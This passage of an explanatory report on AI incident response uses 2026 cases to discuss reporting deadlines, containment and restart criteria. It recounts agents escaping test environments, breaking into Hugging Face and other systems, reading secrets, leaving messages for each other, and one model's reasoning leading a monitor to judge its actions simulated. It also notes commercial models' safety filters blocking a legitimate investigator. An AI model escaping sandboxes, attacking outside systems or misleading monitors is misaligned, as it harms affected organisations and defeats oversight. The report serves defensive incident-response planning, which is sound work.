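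Sending the report to a security agency has another drawback. The agency may be able to act quickly against a foreign attacker, but it may also keep the report secret, even from the people whose systems are at risk. The duty would also start only at discovery, so it would not have shortened the delay before OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion. It would cover only models already released to the public, so it would not have applied to the internal evaluation that caused the intrusion, though Ortega notes that the security cases could in principle extend to internal use. A 24-hour deadline would be hard to justify for the retailer's refunds, but it seems justified for the narrow set of dangers the proposal is meant for, such as attacks on power grids, because the agency could act on a rough warning.

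### The German wiki and OpenAI's voluntary framework

In 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts to DSEwiki, a dormant German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | An agent makes its first successful edit |
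| June | A volunteer moderator notices the posts and starts deleting them |
| 21 June | Somebody on OpenAI's own network browses the wiki as a person would |
| 22 June | The editing stops |
| 4 September | Outside researchers publish a report |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges the episode |

If the visit on 21 June means that OpenAI's staff knew about the posts, the company stopped them within about a day and then took 76 days to acknowledge them publicly. The wiki's moderator, an affected party, had noticed the posts without help from OpenAI, which ran the agents.

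OpenAI explained that it had historically treated *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, as a research question to discuss in technical publications. It put the wiki episode in that category. By contrast, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security issue. That case went through ordinary security procedures, and OpenAI made it public the next day, according to SiliconANGLE. The Hugging Face attack was much more serious, but the choice of category also determined whether there was a deadline.

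The law wouldn't have settled the matter either. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU code has deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but that thousands of posts on an abandoned wiki don't fit neatly into either category.

On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for such cases, along with six reports on earlier ones. Previously, it had often waited until it could combine several instances into one report, as ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes. Under the new system, any employee can flag a possible case, and safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate and publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* sets out three tracks:

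| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, including cases where OpenAI may need to notify a third party | No fixed time |

The framework improves on irregular disclosure. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the framework allows publication before an investigation is complete, so OpenAI has accepted at least part of the case for early notices. But the cases most likely to affect outsiders have no deadline. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare intrusion presumably would have too. If it had counted as a minor investigation, the deadline of 12 business days from 12 August would have fallen on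 28 August, almost two weeks before the email.

Of the four elements, the framework has an addressee (the public), a trigger that depends on staff judgment, and a period for the simpler cases. The only consequence for missing the target is embarrassment. OpenAI has said it wants more objective criteria and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. In the meantime, it could add a deadline for telling an affected party privately, even before it finishes investigating.

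### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The United States already requires early notices for another kind of autonomous system. In June 2021, its road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report crashes. A company had one day to report a serious crash, such as one that killed someone or sent them to hospital, and had to send an update on the tenth day.

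The rule has an unusually strict trigger: a company must report a crash if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so the company can't delay while it argues about whether the system was to blame. The deadline is counted from when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a lawsuit or a press story, even if it hasn't verified the facts. An equivalent rule for the retailer would count the deadline from the first complaint about a missing account.

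Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, showed how a timely report can still mislead. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash on time but left out the dragging, which some employees already knew about, and left it out again in the ten-day update. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, after seeing the full video. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. Separately that year, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and it paid another $500,000.

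An early notice can be brief, but it has to include the worst thing the company knows. The omission would have been harder if the company had been required to state on a form what the system did after the first harm, or to hand over the video with the report. Any penalty for late reports has to apply to false and incomplete ones too.

In June 2025, NHTSA extended the one-day deadline to five days to reduce the burden on companies. If a fault causes one serious crash in a fleet every ten days, the extra four days would allow an average of 0.4 more crashes before the regulator heard of the first. That matters significantly if the regulator would act on the first report, but hardly at all if it would wait for more evidence anyway. In the Cruise case, regulators took 22 days to suspend the permits, mostly because they were missing a fact, so four days would probably have made little difference.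 Companies may also write better first reports if they have more time, though not if they have decided to leave something out.

A strict trigger doesn't guarantee timely reports either. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of the company's reports had arrived several months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Outsiders can sometimes spot such delays because police, insurers and newspapers record crashes independently, but nobody keeps an independent record of deleted customer accounts.

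### Reporting duties in twenty jurisdictions

Most countries have no comparable duty for AI. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China, as they stood on 30 July 2026. Of the 105 records they collected on serious incident reporting, 27 were provisions that impose or recommend a duty, and 78 were confirmed absences, where the researchers checked an instrument and found no such duty. One jurisdiction can account for several absences, so these figures don't show what share of countries have no rule. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own, although two of these, France and Germany, are subject to the EU's.

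Of the 27 provisions, only six stated a period in hours or days, and 19 stated no consequence. Three stated both a period and a consequence. Two of these are in the EU's AI Act, though one of them, Article 73, doesn't yet apply to high-risk systems. The third is a Brazilian rule that gives courts 72 hours to report harmful events involving generative AI. Outside the EU, no provider in the sample was under a binding duty already in force.

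Many countries use older reporting channels for AI incidents, such as those for cyberattacks or financial crime. The bodies that receive these reports already have staff and powers, and some deadlines are short. In India, some reports must reach the national cyber response team within six hours. But these channels only require reports of the kinds of events they were set up to cover. If the retailer's agent deletes thousands of accounts without exposing personal data to outsiders, interrupting the service or making a suspicious payment, a country that relies on these channels may not require a report.

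Schwab and colleagues counted what the texts require but didn't measure whether anyone complies. Regulators might learn of incidents through good relations with companies even without a written duty to report, or receive no reports despite a complete one. The survey is therefore much stronger evidence about gaps in the law than about how quickly regulators hear of problems. The paper is also still a working draft.

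### Duties that contracts must supply

Every reporting duty in the survey asks one party to report on its own model, service or deployment. The provider's duty under the EU code runs to the AI Office, so the provider could report a serious fault on time without telling the retailers whose agents have it. The retailer has no duty under the AI Act to warn the provider either, as long as its support agent isn't high-risk. Contracts have to fill both gaps. For the retailer, reasonable terms might be:

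| From | To | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Provider | Staff suspect that the model caused a harmful action | 4 hours |
| Provider | Every retailer that may have the fault | A monitor or another operator's report suggests a fault in the model | 1 hour if the harm may be permanent, otherwise 24 hours |
| Cloud host | Retailer, and the provider if privacy terms allow | A check of the agent's traffic raises a serious flag | 1 hour |
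| Retailer | Customer | The agent has probably deleted her account or exposed her address | 24 hours |

If the retailer keeps deleted accounts for 14 days, the last deadline gives a customer almost two weeks to ask for her account back. Under a 15-day deadline, the message could arrive the day after the backup expired.

Deadlines in separate contracts can add up. If a courier has 72 hours to tell the retailer about missing parcels, the retailer has 72 hours to tell the provider, and the provider has 72 hours to tell other retailers, the warning can take nine days even if everyone is on time. The parties can shorten this by sending urgent notices to everyone at once, or by counting all the deadlines from when the first party learned of the fault. The second method leaves the later parties less time, so it works only if the contract also penalises the first party for withholding the news.

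A notice should also require the recipient to keep its records. The provider keeps conversations for 30 days. If the retailer discovers a fault on day 20 and waits 15 days to report it, the provider will already have deleted the conversations from the first five days. With a four-hour deadline, the provider would still have all of them.

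## Containing damage found late and deciding when to resume

A four-hour reporting deadline doesn't help customers whose accounts the agent deleted three weeks before anyone noticed. By then, the retailer can only limit the damage. It has to stop further deletions, save the records, search for similar cases, tell the people affected, and restore or pay for what they lost. Then it has to decide when the agent can work again. Each step may depend on records that another company holds or that somebody has already deleted.

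### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was both provider and operator, and Hugging Face was the affected party. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's 26 August technical report.

| Date | Event |
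|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in a test, and on-call staff advise that they don't need to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
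| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | After another alert, OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks and is still holding back its largest planned run |
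| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research organisations publish reports |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the largest run |

Hugging Face knew about the attack first. It could remove the intruder from its own servers, but it couldn't switch off the agents because it didn't know who was running them. OpenAI could have switched them off at any time, but it didn't learn of their role until four days after Hugging Face's public announcement. It had begun stopping the tests the day before it learned this, only because the agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems. Without that attack, the agents might have kept running for longer.

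The two companies were already in contact on 17 July about a different question. On 20 July, Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation. If Hugging Face had already found that address by 17 July and mentioned it then, the companies might have made the connection three days sooner. An affected party that doesn't know who attacked it should contact every company whose systems appear in its logs.

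According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the decision on 27 June to let the test continue and the response on 19 July, which are the most useful events for someone planning a response.

### Stopping every copy of the agent

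On 19 July, the alert came at 12.03 pm (UTC) and staff began stopping the tests at 5.37 pm. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a newer rule for the most serious alerts from its monitoring system. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. If the rule had applied on 19 July, the tests would have stopped about two hours before the agents read the secrets, but that alert came from a different tool, so the rule might not have covered it.

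The decision on 27 June is harder to judge. Staff had traced the strange activity to a cybersecurity test, where strange activity is normal. But pausing an internal test causes little disruption compared with pausing a service, so a fairly weak suspicion would have justified a pause that day, two weeks before the attack.

OpenAI also needed several attempts to stop everything. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models mainly responsible for the attack. On 29 July, they found another version still in light use. The retailer's agent may run in more places than its managers remember, such as the website, the phone app and a nightly job that clears old accounts. The provider's billing records can help find these places because they show which of the retailer's accounts are still calling the model.

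### Saving records before cleaning up

Cleaning up can destroy the evidence of who caused the damage. OpenAI's agents had stored files in somebody else's account on an outside service. OpenAI removed the files from public view but preserved them, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face login credentials among them. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and OpenAI realized that the companies were probably investigating the same incident. Without the files, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover this.

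For the retailer, saving records also means suspending automatic deletion. Suppose the agent wrongly deletes one account a day for 30 days, and backups last 14 days. When the retailer discovers the fault, it can restore 14 accounts for $100 each, but it has lost the other 16, at a cost of $5,000 each. If the agent is turned off but backups keep expiring for another week, seven more accounts become unrecoverable and the harm grows by $34,300.

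The retailer should ask the provider, the cloud host, the payment processor and the courier to suspend deletion within the same hour. It should also ask each for written confirmation that deletion has stopped, because a company may agree to save its records while an automated system keeps erasing them. Under zero retention, only the retailer's own copies of the conversations will exist.

Lost records can sometimes be recovered from other sources. SiliconANGLE reports that after a moderator deleted posts that OpenAI's agents had made on the German wiki, outside researchers rebuilt the pages from the site's edit history. Authorities may also want the evidence preserved. Constantin reports that 15 US states demanded this after the Hugging Face attack.

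Someone must also be able to analyse what the companies save. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The company first tried to analyse it with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to an open model on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. It recommends that other companies choose and test such a model before they need one.

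### Searching for similar cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did. A later Anthropic assessment adds a fourth incident.

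| | First three incidents | Fourth incident |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | The earliest in April 2026 | January 2026 |
| When Anthropic found it | 24 July | August |
| When Anthropic told the affected organisations | 27 July | By early September |
| When Anthropic told the public | 30 July | Early September |

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the first day of the search, before it had confirmed any of the incidents. Its search covered 141,006 runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The search missed the January incident because Anthropic had overlooked a set of records from tests that also involved internet access. Staff found these records only while collecting material for METR to review.

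Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The narrower search could have missed incidents because Anthropic had based it on its beliefs about which tests had internet access, and mistakes about internet access had caused the incidents. Similarly, a retailer that searches only the conversations in which it thinks the agent could delete accounts could miss deletions in other conversations.

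Relying on the agent's own explanations is risky too. When Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents, it found that one kind would have missed Claude Mythos 5 uploading malicious software to a public site, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was a simulation. The retailer should therefore compare each deletion with the customer's own messages, not with the agent's summary of what she wanted. If the messages are gone, failed logins to deleted accounts may reveal some of the customers who never asked to leave.

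Two companies shared responsibility for the tests' configuration. Irregular, a contractor, had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding with Anthropic left them connected to the internet. Neither company noticed, although either could have checked the connections or read the logs more thoroughly. Anthropic decided to approach the repairs as if the responsibility were its own. This approach is also sensible for a retailer and its provider, because they can repair a fault before they agree on who should pay for it.

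These incidents happened in tests where models were told to break into computers and ran without some of the safeguards that protect the public versions. Anthropic found that the cyber safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the first three incidents. The incidents therefore don't indicate how often a support agent will cause harm. But a retailer can also misunderstand what its provider has configured, and its customers may not notice the damage, just as the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't detected the intrusions. The Indian Express reports that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, like OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed incidents months afterwards.

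### Telling people and repairing the damage

When Anthropic published its account, it was still trying to reach the third organisation. The retailer could find it even harder to reach a customer, because an agent that deletes her account may delete her email address with it. The retailer may be able to get her contact details from the courier or the payment processor, if privacy law allows them to share the details and the retailer asks before they are deleted.

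A company may also discover more affected parties later. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that its agents had used accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack, and said it would continue to notify the services' owners. The responsible company doesn't always notify affected parties before an incident becomes public. NDTV reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after others had made them public.

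Anthropic's first account shows the risk of naming a cause in an early notice. In July, the company said its incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had appeared to believe their targets were simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. The correction mattered for repairing the models, but the affected organisations needed to secure their systems whichever explanation was right.

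The retailer can reverse some of the harm by restoring accounts from backups and correcting refunds. When the records are gone, it may have to compensate a customer without knowing exactly what she lost. It should accept her description of the loss if that description is plausible, since the retailer's own agent destroyed the evidence. If the provider's update caused the fault, the retailer can pay the customer now and claim the money from the provider later.

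### What must be shown before a restart

OpenAI's first restart failed quickly. On 5 and 6 July, it closed the routes the agents had used, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet by another route. The repair removed one flaw but didn't change the agents' tendency to look for others. The incident response leaders also hadn't understood why the messages agents were leaving for one another mattered.

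A company should therefore show that the fault doesn't recur in the conditions that produced it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the attack, along with a chance to attack surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, tried this in 56% of tests when run without its production safeguards, while the newer Astra never did. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about how well the simulation predicts real behaviour. It is best to set the pass mark before seeing the results, because someone eager to restart could call 30% a great improvement.

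The retailer can replay the conversations that led to mistaken deletions and then count how many new requests the agent handles correctly. If a share *p* of deletions is harmful, the chance of seeing no harmful ones in *n* deletions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *n* = 3/*p*. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of deletions are harmful, the retailer needs about 600 deletions in a row with no harmful ones.

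At two deletions an hour, a trial of 600 deletions takes 12.5 days. Showing that fewer than 1% of refunds are wrong takes 300 refunds, or two and a half hours, plus the time needed to check them against warehouse records. During the trial, the retailer can hold each deletion for approval, which costs $5 per deletion, or $3,000 in total, and protects customers from most of the mistakes. The trial won't detect a fault that appears only in unusual conditions, such as a holiday sale.

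### OpenAI's written procedure

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* appeared on 28 May 2026, a month before staff decided not to stop the test. It outlines a more detailed internal document, the AI Safety Incident Response Plan. A monitor, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press may first flag a possible incident. Staff then decide whether it is an incident and how severe it is, and notify the relevant teams. Response teams look for the cause, scope and effects, and contain the incident "if necessary". Other staff determine whether the law requires a report.

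The framework leaves important decisions to judgement. It sets no time limit for stopping a system and no conditions for restarting one. OpenAI may contact outsiders even when the law doesn't require it, if staff consider this "advisable", and may review what went wrong "if needed". The internal plan may be more exact, as public summaries often omit operating details. A separate plan covers cybersecurity incidents, but OpenAI later acknowledged that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit neatly into either category.

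After the attack, OpenAI said it would define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause a system or approve its restoration. These changes address gaps, but they don't settle what evidence the approver should require before restoring a system.

### Restarting on a date, on evidence or in stages

Suppose the retailer's agent is completely off, which costs $500 an hour. Of this, $300 comes from not answering questions, $195 from not handling refunds and $5 from not handling deletions. The provider and the retailer turn out to need three days to show that the agent can safely answer questions, seven days for refunds and 14 for deletions.

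| Way of restarting | Lost service | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Everything restarts after seven days | $84,000 | The agent makes about 336 deletions before anyone has shown that they are safe |
| Everything waits until the evidence is complete | $168,000 | Customers wait two weeks for answers that the agent could have given safely after three days |
| Each function restarts when it passes | $56,000 | Staff must know which functions are working and keep them separate |

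A fixed restart date lets the retailer plan how long it will need temporary staff, but the repair may finish earlier or later. Waiting for evidence is safer, though the retailer can't tell its customers or temporary staff how long the outage will last. The provider can reduce this uncertainty by fixing dates for progress reports while leaving the restart date open. Restarting in stages is usually best if the agent's functions are separate. If it uses the same faulty memory to answer questions and delete accounts, a good record on questions is little evidence that it will delete accounts correctly.

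OpenAI used more than one of these approaches. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models learn by attempting tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It announced the length of the pause but didn't say whether it had chosen that length in advance. It held its largest planned run until new safety requirements were in place, but when it announced the restart, it didn't list the results that had satisfied them. It restored other research work piece by piece, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller runs.

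Anthropic also restarted in stages. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by 31 August the company had resumed its internal cybersecurity tests and allowed outside partners to resume theirs under new rules. Partners must check that the test environment is sealed off before every test, and must monitor the model as it works. Most of the paused training was running again, but some high-risk parts were still awaiting human review.

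These pauses affected tests and training, so few customers would have noticed them. Customers are more likely to notice the safeguards that follow a pause. If OpenAI's monitor interrupts Astra in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but if a business runs Astra in its own software through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. The retailer's agent might be stopped after paying a refund but before recording it, and the next attempt would then pay the customer again. The retailer should test for this before it accepts a restarted model. Monitoring also uses computing power, and OpenAI estimates that checking its research work takes about 20% as much as the work itself.

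### A drill for the retailer

The retailer can rehearse all of this with 20 invented customers in a separate copy of its systems. Over the ten days beforehand, somebody outside the customer-service team deletes the invented customers' accounts on different dates, all recent enough that the backups still exist. She gives a few deletions a plausible but false explanation in the agent's notes, and puts two in a part of the records that staff don't usually search. One of the invented customers then complains at 2 am on a Saturday.

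| Task | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| The night shift disables the deletion tool and cancels queued deletions | 30 minutes after the complaint arrives |
| Staff suspend the expiry of backups and logs, and contact the provider and the cloud host | 1 hour, with written confirmation from both companies within 4 hours |
| Staff find the planted deletions | All 20 within 24 hours, including those with false explanations |
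| Staff contact the invented customers | All 20 within 24 hours, without using the deleted records |
| Staff restore the accounts | All 20 within 48 hours, with complete order histories |
| A manager asks to restart the agent before the checks are complete | The person responsible refuses and names the missing evidence |

The retailer can adjust these times, but should do so before the drill. The calls to the provider and the cloud host should be real, so the drill also tests the on-call numbers. The retailer can tell staff that a drill will happen that month, but not which night. If staff find only 18 of the 20 deletions, the retailer should work out why they missed the other two and run the search again.

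A plan probably won't work in practice if it names a department where it should name a person, or if nobody on the night shift has ever used the stop switch. Other bad signs are a plan that says "as appropriate" where it needs a number, and staff who have to ask another company how long their own backups last. Perfect scores on every drill may mean the drills are too easy. The most worrying sign is a list of failures from the last drill that nobody has fixed.
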